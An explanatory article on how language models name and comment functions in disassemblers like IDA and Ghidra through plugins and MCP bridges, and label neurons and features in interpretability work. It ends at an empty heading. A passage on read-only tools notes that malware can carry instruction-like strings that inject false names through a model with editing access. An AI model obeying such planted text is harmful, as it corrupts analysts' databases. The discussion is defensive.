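# Machine-written annotations in reverse-engineering tools and neural network interpretability: producing, marking, reviewing and trusting them

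## What is being annotated, and what an annotation does

An annotation is a name, comment, type or description attached to one part of a program or neural network to record what that part does. Reverse engineers annotate programs whose source code they do not have. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines reverse engineering as extracting knowledge from artifacts to deduce "their design, function, and operation". Interpretability researchers annotate neural networks, whose inner parts form during training and are not individually designed. Language models now write annotations in both fields.

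### Binaries and what compilation removes

A compiler translates source code, which people write, into machine code, which a processor runs. The result is a binary. The processor locates a value by its position in memory, such as 16 bytes into some block, and doesn't use the programmer's name for it, `timeout`. So compilation removes variable names and types, as *Behavioral Containment* (2026) sets out, and turns the fields of a structure into constant offsets.

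Function names can survive for longer. A binary may carry a symbol table, which lists names with their addresses, and debug information. On Linux the debug information is in the DWARF format, which according to *REFORGE* (2026) records each function's source name, where it was declared and its address range. Vendors usually strip out both before shipping. *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes stripping as standard practice and notes that it slows attackers and competitors considerably. It slows defenders analysing malware just as much.

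*SoK* (2026), a survey of 246 research papers on AI-assisted binary analysis, calls the loss irreversible and lists abstractions and design intent among the things that may be lost along with names and types. A name added later is therefore an inference from what the code does, though it may happen to match the original.

### What the analyst sees

The two most important tools here are IDA, a commercial product from Hex-Rays, and Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency. Both are disassemblers, which turn the bytes of a binary into readable processor instructions. Both also offer a decompiler, which produces approximate C-like code, often called pseudocode. According to the help page for Ghidra's *Decompiler*, the tool follows data through a function, reassembles expressions that the compiler had split into separate operations, and recognises a value that moves from the stack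 to one register and then another as a single variable.

A decompiler cannot work out names this way, so it uses placeholders that contain no guess about what the code or data is for. In IDA, `sub_401a20` means "a subroutine that starts at address 401a20", `loc_` marks another location in the code and `off_` marks data containing a pointer. Ghidra uses names like `FUN_0013a1f0` for functions and `param_1` for a function's first parameter. Hex-Rays' *Igor’s tip of the week #34* explains that IDA generates its placeholders each time it prints the code instead of storing them.

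*SK2Decompile* shows how much this matters by presenting the same pseudocode with and without symbols. With symbols, the functions have names such as `deadlock_search`, `change_victim` and `rc_unlock`, and a reader can guess within seconds that the code handles deadlocks in a database, quite possibly MySQL. Without them, the reader sees names such as `sub_100390` and `sub_FFB80` and has to work out what the code does.

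The analyst has a few other aids besides the pseudocode. For IDA, Hex-Rays' *Basic Usage* describes a window listing every function the tool has recognised, with its address and length; cross-references, which list all the places that refer to a given function or data item; and comments. An ordinary comment appears only on its own line, while a "repeatable" comment also appears at every location that refers to that line. Ghidra has five kinds of comment, and its repeatable kind works in much the same way, except where the referring line already has a comment of its own.

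All of this goes into an analysis database, a file separate from the binary. Hex-Rays lists the contents in *Igor’s Tip of the Week #174*: names, comments, function boundaries, types, and a copy of all the data the tool loaded from the original file. Editing the database does not change the executable. Because the database includes that copy, IDA no longer needs the original file after loading it, so an analyst can share all the names with a colleague by sending only the database.

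### One rename, seen from its callers

Here is some simplified pseudocode, invented for illustration. The first function is short, and two other functions call it.

```c
int sub_401a20(unsigned char *a1, int a2)
{
  int v2 = 0;
  for ( int i = 0; i < a2; ++i )
    v2 += a1[i];
  return v2 & 0xFF;
}

// inside sub_401b10
if ( sub_401a20(a1, a2 - 1) != a1[a2 - 1] )
  return -1;

// inside sub_402c40
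a1[a2] = sub_401a20(a1, a2);
```

The function adds up the bytes in a buffer and keeps the lowest eight bits of the total. An analyst who works this out might rename it `checksum8`. (IDA would reject `byte_sum`, because it reserves the prefix `byte_` for its own placeholders.) The analyst makes one edit, in one place, and the two callers now read:

```c
// inside sub_401b10
if ( checksum8(a1, a2 - 1) != a1[a2 - 1] )
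  return -1;

// inside sub_402c40
a1[a2] = checksum8(a1, a2);
```

`sub_401b10` and `sub_402c40` are now partly understandable, although nobody has annotated either of them. One compares a checksum with the last byte of a message and stops if they differ. The other appends a checksum to a message.

This works because the tool ties a name to an address. In Ghidra's example, the instruction "call 0x103f2d" becomes "call printf" once the label `printf` belongs to that address. Every instruction that refers to the address then shows the label instead of the number. The pseudocode also changes. According to Ghidra's *Decompiler Window*, any rename or change of type makes each open window decompile its function again. Renaming a function with 200 callers changes 200 lines. If the analyst had called the earlier function `verify_signature`, both its callers would look as though they involved cryptography,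 and anyone naming the callers next would start from that mistake.

Unlike names, types change how the decompiler analyzes code. In an example from Hex-Rays, the decompiler took a variable for an integer because the code first used it in a subtraction, but the variable was really a pointer to bytes. Setting the right type removes the clutter of conversions and makes the code easier to follow. In Ghidra, a type that the user sets on a variable is "forcing", which means that the decompiler treats it as unalterable and may spread it to other variables. Ghidra's *Program Annotations Affecting the Decompiler* warns that an incorrect type may make the output worse, and the next annotator, human or machine, would then work from that output.

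### Neurons, attention heads and features

A neural network is a long calculation that uses millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The smallest part that people commonly label is a neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights stay the same after training, while the activation depends on the input.

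Attention heads are parts of the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to the other tokens available to it, then carries over information from the heavily weighted ones. One head might put most of its weight on the previous mention of the same person.

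Researchers would like each neuron to correspond to one idea, but some neurons activate strongly on several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook account, presents this as something networks often do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more cautious and uses the phrase "If superposition is real".

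The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a concrete case. The network under study turns each patch of an image into a vector *x* of 768 numbers. The autoencoder turns *x* into a much longer vector *z* of 8,192 numbers and then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*:

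```
z  = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)
x' = W_dec · z + b_dec
loss = reconstruction error + λ · mean(|z|)
```

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises the loss. Its first term keeps the rebuilt vector *x'* close to the original, and its second term penalises large values in *z*, so that only a few of the 8,192 entries are active on any one patch. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and its value is that feature's activation. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name.

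*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two real features always occur together in the data, no amount of training on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. The features that an autoencoder finds, and that labels describe, are one workable way of dividing up the activations, and another autoencoder may divide them differently. Binaries have a mild version of the same problem. Compilers often inline functions, copying the body of one into another, so what the disassembler shows as a single function may contain several that the programmer wrote.

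### What a feature label looks like

Nobody can read a feature's meaning off a list of 768 weights, so researchers look at the inputs on which its activation is highest. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical viewer. For each feature it shows the passages with the highest activations, with a coloured line under each token for the value there, and a box in which users can type text of their own and see how the feature reacts. The example feature is active on statistics from sporting events. An entry for a feature like that might look as follows (the passages and numbers are made up):

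**Label: "statistics from a sports match"**

| Activation | Passage, with the peak token in bold |
|---|---|
| 9.4 | finished with **27** points and 11 rebounds |
| 8.9 | threw for **312** yards and two touchdowns |
| 8.1 | saved **nine** of ten shots on target |
| 0.0 | the company reported **27** million in sales |

The label fits the passages, but so would "numbers in sports reports" and, since none of the passages is about a team, "how one player performed". To find out which is right, somebody has to try a new sentence about a team's total score.

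A language model can write the label from a page like this. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which deals with image features, gives the model more evidence than usual: images with high and low activation, overlays showing where in the picture the activation is strong, and versions of the picture rebuilt with the feature turned down and turned up. The prompt tells the model to answer in exactly one sentence, without mentioning the examples, the activations or its reasoning. This keeps the label tidy but leaves out the evidence behind it.

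### An original name, or none

A function in a binary usually had a name in its source code. Anyone who compiles the same source with debug information can recover that name and compare it with a guess, which is how benchmarks like *REFORGE* obtain their answer key. The function's behaviour is also exact. The binary contains all the instructions, so an analyst can read or run them, and code that adds up bytes does so on every input. However, compilers generate some functions that no programmer named, and some programmers deliberately obscure their code.

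No author ever named the components of a neural network, so an annotator has no developer to ask and no original file to recover. Every weight is available and the arithmetic is as exact as a processor's, but that arithmetic may not correspond to any short phrase. A programmer makes a function because some job seemed worth separating and naming, so someone annotating a function is usually looking for an answer that exists. Training puts no such pressure on a neuron, which may do a bit of one thing and a bit of another, or take part in something English has no word for. Whether a one-phrase answer exists for a component is therefore an open question, and a fluent label can easily hide that.

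### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs tools to act on anything. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, such as a function name and its arguments, and the surrounding software carries it out and puts the result back into the model's input. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop lets an agent look at a result and decide what to try next, whereas in one-pass labelling a model gets a fixed page of evidence and answers once. In a disassembler, an agent's tools might decompile a function or list its callers. In interpretability work, they might run a network on a new sentence and report an activation.

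The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering tools to models. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes the host, which is the AI application the person uses, from the servers, which are programs that provide tools and data; for each server the host runs a client that handles the connection. The client can ask a server for its tools with a `tools/list` request, and gets back each tool's name, a description and the inputs it expects. A `tools/call` request then runs one. Leaving out the metadata, a rename might travel like this, if a server offered a tool called `rename_function`:

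```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "rename_function",
            "arguments": {"address": "0x401a20",
                          "new_name": "checksum8"}}}
```

A Model Context Protocol server connected to IDA or Ghidra can let a model write its guesses directly into the analysis database. The protocol's specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them on its own. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, so whether anyone is asked depends on the application.

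The protocol version released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also removed sessions, so each request is now independent. If a server needs to keep information between calls, such as which of several open databases the model is working on, it can give the model an identifier to send back with each call.

### Three claims in one phrase

Annotations are short, so the same few words can describe what a part responds to, what it computes or what it is for. It helps to separate these claims.

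| Claim | The function `sub_401a20` | The sports feature |
|---|---|---|
| What it responds to | Runs whenever a message arrives or leaves | Is active on statistics in sports reports |
| What it computes | Adds up bytes and keeps the lowest eight bits | Detects one direction in the activations and adds another, which raises the score for "Sports" |
| What it is for | Catches messages damaged on the way | Helps the classifier recognise sports articles |

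Claims about what a part responds to come from observing it. They are the easiest claims to make, but they cover only the cases that somebody observed. *SoK* points out that an analyst who runs a program to see what it does observes only the executions that took place. A list of a feature's top activations has the same limit. It also has a selection bias, because it leaves out every input that activated the feature only weakly.

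The two fields differ most in how people work out what a part computes. For a small function like this one, they can read the instructions. This works for much everyday code but not for every program, and *SoK* notes that known limits of computability rule out perfect automatic recovery in general. For a feature, they have to look at two sets of weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature in a language model as a pair of these sets. The encoder weights read from the network's running state and determine whether the feature is active, and the decoder weights write back to that state when it is. Comparing the encoder weights with the model's input vocabulary shows which tokens the feature responds to, while comparing the decoder weights with the output vocabulary shows which tokens it makes more likely. A person may be able to make sense of one set but not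 the other. A label that a model wrote from top-activating examples describes only what activates the feature, even if it seems to describe the whole feature.

Purpose is the hardest thing to annotate. A function's purpose lies partly outside the function, in its callers and in what the program is supposed to do, but a programmer at least intended something that the annotation can match or miss. Nobody intended a neural network feature to do anything, so its purpose, if it has one, has to mean its contribution to the network's behaviour. The natural way to find that contribution is to change the feature's value and see what happens to the output. The viewer in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the sports feature tends to be active when the model correctly classifies a sports article. This suggests that the feature contributes to the classification,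 but the model could be reaching its answer another way while the feature happens to be active too.

Even the name `checksum8` mixes two of these claims. The addition is visible in the instructions, but the "check" depends on what the callers do with the result. If an analyst had read only the function, `sum_bytes` would have been a better name.

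## Letting a language model rename and comment inside a disassembler

Analysts connect language models to disassemblers in two main ways. With a plugin, the analyst picks a function and the plugin sends that function's pseudocode to a model, which returns names or a comment. With a protocol bridge, the analyst gives the model a task, and the model chooses which functions to read and what to edit.

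### Plugins

Gepetto is an IDA plugin that explains functions and renames their variables. Hex-Rays (2022) lists its release date as 4 December 2022. *Geppetto IDA-Pro script without dependencies and with gpt-4o* (luca-m, 2024) is a cut-down version that is short enough to follow from beginning to end.

The analyst right-clicks in the pseudocode window and chooses "Rename variables". The script decompiles the function under the cursor and sends the text to OpenAI with a request for better variable names in JSON, with the old names as keys and no explanation. The request runs in a background thread, so IDA stays usable. The script then finds the part of the answer in curly brackets and renames the variables one by one. If it can't find valid JSON, it sends the answer back to the model to fix.

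For the byte-adding function `sub_401a20`, the answer might be:

```json
{"a1": "buffer", "a2": "length", "v2": "total"}
```

The pseudocode would then read:

```c
int sub_401a20(unsigned char *buffer, int length)
{
  int total = 0;
  for ( int i = 0; i < length; ++i )
    total += buffer[i];
  return total & 0xFF;
}
```

The function is still named `sub_401a20` because this command only renames variables. The other command, "Explain function", prompts the model for an explanation and a better function name, then writes the whole answer into the function's comment, replacing any existing comment. The analyst has to copy the suggested name by hand.

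Neither command shows the analyst anything before it changes the database, and a small bug in luca-m's script makes this riskier. When the script sends a broken answer back for fixing, it uses the cursor's position at that moment to decide where to apply the new names. If the analyst has moved to another function by then, the script applies them there. Most functions in IDA have a variable named `a1` or `v2`, so some of the renames would succeed in the wrong function.

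Atredis' *aiDAPal*, another IDA plugin, runs a 4.4 GB model, fine-tuned on Hex-Rays pseudocode, on the analyst's own machine. It then opens a dialog where the analyst accepts or rejects the results before any change to the pseudocode.

Researchers at Arizona State University, the University of Padua and the French institute EURECOM built a third plugin, DAILA, for a study of how people work with such tools. According to *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), DAILA combines the AI features of existing plugins. It runs in IDA, Ghidra, the commercial disassembler Binary Ninja and the open-source framework angr, and can use different language models.

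Simple plugins are cheap and predictable, but the model receives only what the plugin puts into the prompt. In luca-m's version of Gepetto, the prompt contains only one function. For `sub_401a20`, the prompt would leave out the callers, which contain the evidence that the sum is a checksum.

### Bridges, and the path of one rename

Some of a bridge's tools only read the program, and others rename items, add comments or set types. The analyst might write "rename every function that still has a placeholder name", and the model then calls tools until it determines that the job is done.

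GhidraMCP, by the developer LaurieWired, is a widely copied bridge for Ghidra. It consists of a Java plugin that runs inside Ghidra and a separate Python program. The Java code appears in the file *GhidraMCP_class_bench.jsonl* in a dataset by Tswatery, and the Python code appears in *bridge mcp ghidra*, an entry in Glama's directory of MCP servers. A rename involves four processes: the model, which usually runs on its provider's servers; the host application, such as Claude Desktop; the Python bridge; and Ghidra, where the plugin runs a small web server on port 8080.

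1. The host starts the bridge and sends it a `tools/list` request. The bridge returns its tools, including `rename_function`, which takes an old name and a new name. The host adds the descriptions to the model's input.
2. The model requests `decompile_function` for `FUN_00401a20`. The host passes the request to the bridge, which forwards it to Ghidra, and the pseudocode comes back the same way.
3. The model requests `rename_function`, with `FUN_00401a20` as the old name and `checksum8` as the new one. The host may stop here and ask the analyst.
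4. The host writes a `tools/call` message to the bridge's standard input, the channel through which one program can feed text to another on the same machine.
5. The bridge turns the message into a web request to Ghidra, a POST to `/renameFunction` with the body `oldName=FUN_00401a20&newName=checksum8`.
6. The plugin hands the job to the thread that runs Ghidra's interface and opens a transaction called "Rename function via HTTP". It goes through the program's functions until it finds one with the old name, sets the new name and closes the transaction. The database has now changed.
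7. The plugin replies "Renamed successfully". The bridge returns this text to the host, which adds it to the model's input, and the model carries on.

Neither the Python code nor the Java code has an approval step, so the rename happens without approval unless the host stops for it at step 3. The plugin also stores the new name as `USER_DEFINED`, the category Ghidra uses for names an analyst typed. A fork of the bridge, also listed as Glama's *bridge mcp ghidra*, describes such names to the model as "analyst-created".

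Some smaller details can mislead the model. The plugin looks up a function by its bare name and stops at the first match, so it may rename the wrong one if functions in different namespaces share a name. Another GhidraMCP tool avoids this by taking an address. The bridge waits five seconds for a response, but the plugin allows the decompiler thirty, so the model gets a failed request if a function takes ten seconds to decompile. If Ghidra's interface is busy during a rename, the bridge can report a failure even though Ghidra makes the change a few seconds later.

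When a rename does fail, the model receives only "Rename failed", because the plugin writes the reason to Ghidra's log. A different bridge, for IDA, returns more specific errors. Its plugin, whose code appears in Glama's *ida_rename_function*, first checks that the old name exists, that it belongs to a function and that no other item has the new name. Each check has its own error message, so a model that proposes `checksum8` twice receives an error that the name is already in use. The plugin then calls IDA's own `set_name`, which by default fails if the name contains invalid characters, according to Hex-Rays' *set_name*. IDA gives no reason for that failure, so the plugin can only report that the format may be invalid or that IDA may have some other restriction.

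Bridges vary in how strictly they treat a vague request. *PyGhidra-MCP*, available on PyPI, returns an error if a variable name is missing or ambiguous within a function, instead of picking a likely candidate. This is safer for annotation because a model can correct a request that returns an error, but won't check for a rename applied to the wrong variable.

### What the tools' makers warn about

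Duncan Ogilvie, who publishes as mrexodia, wrote ida-pro-mcp, the bridge that Cisco's threat researchers chose for their trials. The README, *IDA Pro MCP*, says that language models are prone to hallucination and that converting between integers and bytes is "especially problematic". Decompilers produce many such conversions. Take this line:

```c
if ( *(int *)a1 == 1179403647 )
```

The number is `0x464C457F` in hexadecimal. An x86 processor stores the lowest byte first, so in memory the four bytes are `7F 45 4C 46`, which begin every Linux executable. The last three are the letters "ELF". A model can name the function `is_elf_file` if it converts the number correctly, but with a wrong digit it will miss the connection or find a different one. Ogilvie's bridge therefore includes a tool, `int_convert`, that shows a number as decimal, hexadecimal, bytes and text, and the sample prompt tells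 the model in capital letters not to convert numbers itself. The model may still convert them, so constants are worth checking when reviewing a comment.

The README also warns that models do badly on obfuscated code, and advises analysts to remove the obfuscation before using one. The obfuscation methods it lists include encrypted strings, which become readable only while the program runs, and control flow flattening, which cuts a function into pieces and routes them through one switch. In both cases, the pseudocode lacks the evidence a person would use to choose a name.

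Identifying library code first also helps. IDA's FLIRT compares functions with signatures of known libraries, and Lumina, a Hex-Rays service, shares names that other users have given to the same functions. If `sub_4051f0` is `memcpy`, a signature match identifies it without a model, and every function that calls it becomes easier to read.

The README includes a second sample prompt, contributed by another user, that tells the model not to rely on "old, incorrect comments". But the model reads those comments as part of the pseudocode, and nothing marks them as incorrect.

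### The Talos trials

In 2025, Talos, Cisco's threat research group, tested ida-pro-mcp on a small sample of the IcedID malware with about 37 functions. Lumina already held human-written names for these functions, which the researchers could use for comparison. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic hosts, and Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter model that they ran on a desktop computer with a 16 GB graphics card.

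Each model received the same three prompts. The first asked it to start from the program's real entry point and follow the calls, the second asked what a particular function did, and the third asked it to go through every function whose name still began with `sub_`. All three told the model to put `VIBE_` in front of any new function name. None of the prompts said that the file was malicious, because saying so had led the model to assume that every function was. But the first prompt asked the model to judge at the end, from its own findings, whether the file was malicious.

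| Model and task | Time | Tasks carried out | Functions analysed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, from the entry point | 18 min 0 s | 161 | 13 | $2.91 |
| Claude, one named function | 4 min 0 s | 30 | 1 | $1.09 |
| Claude, all remaining functions | 11 min 24 s | 328 | 20 | $13.24 |
| Devstral, from the entry point | 22 min 34 s | 28 | 4 | $0 |
| Devstral, one named function | 18 min 1 s | 25 | 4 | $0 |
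| Devstral, all remaining functions | 46 min 8 s | 106 | 30 | $0 |

The models worked under somewhat different conditions. Claude handled all three prompts in one conversation, but Devstral needed a new conversation for each because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was too small. The researchers also had to give Devstral the last prompt several times because it kept stopping after about a dozen functions. They suspected that the software running the model was cutting off the start of the conversation, including the instructions. The $0 cost excludes electricity and the graphics card.

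Talos judged that both models' function names came close to the human ones, and that some of Claude's, such as `VIBE_CountRunningProcesses`, were more informative. The two models differed more inside the functions. In the code that contacts the malware's server, Devstral left the variable names `v15`, `v25` and `v28` unchanged and wrote only basic comments, while Claude renamed the variables and described what the code did.

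This is weak evidence about accuracy. The researchers compared the names by eye and gave no score. The sample was old and well documented, and Talos points out that both models, which are now old themselves, may have seen analyses of it in training. The cost figures are more useful. Claude's cost per task works out to 1.8 cents in the first run and 4 cents in the last. A bridge's host resends the tool descriptions and earlier results to the model with each new query, so each step costs more as the conversation gets longer. For a program with thousands of functions, it would probably be cheaper to start a new conversation for each group of functions and rely on the names saved in the database to carry over earlier results.

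### Approval before the edit, or undo after it

The analyst can review an edit before it reaches the database, as in aiDAPal's dialog, or let the model write directly and check afterwards. A bridge usually leaves this choice to the host application, whose settings are easy to overlook. According to Glama's *CLAUDE.md*, a copy of the developer notes for ida-pro-mcp, the installer sets the host applications it finds on the analyst's computer to approve all of the bridge's "safe" tools automatically, meaning all those outside the debugger. The model can then rename and comment without the analyst's approval, unless the analyst changes the setting.

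Approving every tool call by hand isn't realistic for a large job. In the Talos trials, Claude carried out 519 tasks in just over 33 minutes, or about one every four seconds. Anyone who had to click to approve each one would soon stop reading them. Approving the read-only tools automatically and holding only the edits for review makes more sense, but a whole program still produces more edits than a person can consider one at a time.

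For a single function, then, I would expect a dialog to work well.

For a whole program, it matters more that the edits are easy to find and reverse. The `VIBE_` prefix is a crude way to mark them, but it works in any tool. Binary Ninja's *Sidekick 26.0* describes a log in Sidekick, its AI add-on, that records every database change as a transaction the user can undo step by step. The server in angr's *MCP Server* lists each tool call with its time, arguments, duration and outcome, which helps an analyst follow the work but doesn't reverse the calls.

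Several bridges can require a token or key to connect, but this doesn't limit what a connected model may edit. GitHub's *GhidraMCP* (not LaurieWired's project of the same name) has no key by default and accepts connections only from the same computer. Its documentation warns that if a user opens the port to other machines without setting a key, anyone who can reach it has full access to Ghidra's programming interface.

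### Read-only or editing tools

With read-only tools, the model can study the program and report its findings, but only a person can add them to the database. This restriction is particularly useful for malware, because a malware author can easily include a string that reads like an instruction to a model. Talos lists prompt injection among the risks. A read-only model that follows such an instruction may write a false report, but a model with editing tools can also fill the database with false names.

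Editing tools often do more than annotate. PyGhidra-MCP has one that deletes a binary from a project, and ida-pro-mcp has tools that change instructions and run Python code inside IDA. A script can make any edit that IDA allows, so blocking the rename tool achieves little if the Python tool stays on. Some bridges make it easier to restrict edits. *IDA Pro MCP Fusion*, for example, offers read-only profiles and keeps unsafe tools off unless the user enables them.

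Editing is useful because the new names help the model with the rest of the work. Once the model has renamed `sub_401a20`, it can read the function's callers without going back to the function itself, even in a new conversation. A model with read-only access has to keep its conclusions in its context window or in a separate file. Some agents never use their editing tools, so they don't get this benefit.

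### How much to annotate, and in what order

An analyst with one question about one function gains little from annotating the other 2,000. Whole-program annotation is worthwhile when several people will use the database, or when nobody knows yet which part matters. It also needs a stopping condition. Talos's last prompt told the model to request pages of the function list until none were left, and to skip functions whose names already began with `VIBE_`.

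The order in which functions are named affects the pseudocode the model works from. If it starts with functions that call no others and works up to their callers, each caller's pseudocode already contains useful names when the model reaches it. In the small example, it would name `sub_401a20` first and then `sub_401b10` and `sub_402c40`. Functions that call each other in a circle have no natural starting point, so the model has to handle them together.

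In its first prompt, Talos had the model work in the opposite order, starting at the entry point and following calls downwards. The model can then skip code that the entry point never leads to, and it has context on why a function runs before naming it. But it first reads each caller while that caller is still full of placeholders. Talos didn't compare the two orders. A reasonable combination is to name from the bottom up, then return to the functions whose purpose depends on their callers. A wrong name at the bottom appears in every caller, though, so the lowest functions deserve the most care.

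### Where the model and the disassembler run

A hosted model receives the pseudocode and strings of whatever the analyst is studying. A contract may forbid this for a customer's unreleased firmware or a confidential incident, and then the model has to run locally. *OGhidra 3*, a Ghidra tool from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, promotes local models for this reason. In Talos's tests, Devstral running on an ordinary desktop took 87 minutes in total and did less thorough work than Claude, which took 33. A small local model does better with short prompts and one function at a time, so it suits a plugin better than a long task through a bridge.

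The disassembler can run with or without a window. In angr's graphical program, the pseudocode updates as the model edits it, so the analyst may notice an obviously wrong name. Running headless, without a window, suits large batches, but nobody watches the edits, so the review has to happen afterwards. Ogilvie's headless server gives each open database its own process, with four at a time by default, and has an option that stops one agent from accidentally switching another to a different database.

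PyGhidra-MCP can do either, but in graphical mode it has to launch Ghidra itself and can't attach to a running copy. An analyst who wants a model's help halfway through a session should check for this limit before choosing a bridge.

### What the vendors offer in late 2026

Hex-Rays now has an official MCP server for IDA, which can attach to a database open in IDA's window or start a headless process if none is open (Hex-Rays, *Agentic IDA with idalib*). In June and July, Hex-Rays' *What's new?* (2026) still described connecting IDA to a model through a community server. Ogilvie has since added a notice at the top of the ida-pro-mcp README recommending the official server instead (mrexodia, *IDA Pro MCP*).

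Hex-Rays also documents a method it calls code mode, in which the agent writes a Python script, runs it on the binary through IDA's library and reads the output. One script can rename hundreds of functions, which saves many tool calls. But the analyst has to approve or refuse all of the script's edits at once, and has to read code to know what they are.

Hex-Rays' *2026 product direction priorities* (2026) announced two further products for analysts and agents. The Knowledge Engine recognises code that resembles known libraries, malware or an organisation's own past analyses, and explains the match. The Semantic Engine answers queries such as which functions use memory from `malloc` without checking that the allocation succeeded. Hex-Rays stresses that the results are deterministic. Names from a Knowledge Engine match are a useful complement to a model's guesses because an analyst can inspect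 the evidence for them.

Binary Ninja has been more cautious with its own server. *MCP Server*, part of the documentation for the development version, describes tools that open and save files and read-only tools for inspecting a program. The server comes in graphical and headless forms, neither of which is included in the Free or Personal edition. Users can make edits with Sidekick, which has a Research mode that leaves the database unmodified and a Transform mode that names variables, rebuilds structures and documents obfuscation. They can set tool permissions for one chat, one workspace or everywhere, and can choose a hosted or local model.

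Ghidra users can choose among several outside projects, including PyGhidra-MCP, OGhidra and the two bridges named GhidraMCP. The second GhidraMCP has 70 tools and carries a notice that it has no connection with the NSA. Talos warns that anyone can upload a server to the public directories and that some servers may contain malicious code. With two projects sharing a name, it is therefore worth checking who wrote a download before giving it access to a database.

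## Having an agent label a network component by experiment

Labelling a network component usually starts with the inputs that activate it most. In one-pass labelling, a language model only describes those inputs. An interpretability agent also creates new inputs to test whether the description holds.

### One-pass labelling

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. Researchers have since applied the same four-step procedure to sparse autoencoder features.

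1. Run the network over a large collection of text and record the component's activation on each token.
2. Keep the passages with the highest activations.
3. Give these passages and activations to a language model and ask for a short description of what activates the component.
4. Save the answer as the label.

OpenAI also used GPT-4 to score the labels. GPT-4 predicted each neuron's activations from its label, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting.

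*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, still labels features this way but treats the results as "brief interpretability anchors", not definitive names. That caution is sensible because the four steps don't guarantee a usable answer. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels, has an unscored entry for number 1950 in GPT-2 Small. The saved explanation is text from GPT-4 Turbo stating that there wasn't enough information to determine what "neuron 4" does.

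### What top examples can't show

A list of top examples contains few near misses. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in Qwen3-4b, a small open language model, that one-pass labelling said detected English negative contractions with "n't". The feature responds to "can't", but its activation was zero when "won't" and "don't" were tried. Passages full of "can't" fit the broad and narrow labels equally well, so telling them apart takes a sentence with a different contraction.

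Top examples also don't show what the component does to the network's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The description "full stops" would fit whether the neuron makes a capital letter more likely in the next word or helps count sentences. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts: the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

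These problems affect even the labels that look best. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates among GPT-4's most confident descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had already found a partial remedy. Its scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised the description based on the neuron's activations on them. An interpretability agent repeats this process until it has an answer it can support.

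### FIND: functions with known behaviour

To test whether an agent can label a component by experiment, researchers need components whose correct labels they already know. *FIND* (2023), a benchmark from the MIT group that later built MAIA, uses artificial functions of known structure.

The agent chooses inputs, such as Japan, Mexico and Peru, and sees the outputs, but it can't look inside the function. Eventually it writes a description, which the researchers can compare with others or use to simulate the function. Suppose the function returns a high value for any country with a Pacific coast. All three inputs would score high, and an agent that stopped there might answer "countries". It would have to try a country without a Pacific coast, such as Brazil, to discover its mistake.

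*FIND* tested both interactive agents, which choose their own inputs, and methods that don't. It concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to robustly automate even high-level interpretability tasks on their own. The group's next system gave the model more tools.

### MAIA's tools and loop

MAIA labels components of networks that process images. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024) built it around GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. GPT-4V receives a task, such as describing unit 122 in layer 4 of a particular network, and the documentation for a small Python library. It then writes short programs, which MAIA's software runs.

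The central call is `system.neuron(images)`. For each image, it returns the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image darkened everywhere except the region that caused that activation. The other tools supply images or help interpret them.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | Finds the 15 images in a large photo collection, ImageNet, that activate the neuron most |
| `text2image` | Generates new images from written prompts, using Stable Diffusion |
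| `edit_images` | Generates an image and an edited version of it, using Instruct-Pix2Pix |
| `describe_images` | Asks a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted region of each image |
| `summarize_images` | Asks a fresh copy of GPT-4V what a set of highlighted regions has in common |
| `log_experiment` | Saves activations, images and notes for use in later experiments |

The fresh copies of GPT-4V have no access to the agent's hypotheses, so they are more likely than the agent to describe what is actually in a blurry image. An agent testing for bow ties may report them when they aren't there.

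GPT-4V follows a loop set out in its prompt. After each result, it summarises what the activating images have in common, lists numbered hypotheses, and writes an experiment that tests all of them. The hypotheses should range from general to very specific, and they can combine unrelated concepts, as in "dogs OR cars OR birds". GPT-4V repeats these steps until it has confirmed or rejected every hypothesis, then writes a description and a short label.

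The agent can't use results in later experiments that it didn't record in the experiment log. GPT-4V decides what to log, so an inconvenient result can drop out of the investigation. Anyone reviewing a MAIA label would do better to have the full record of code and outputs than the log alone.

### One neuron, from first guess to label

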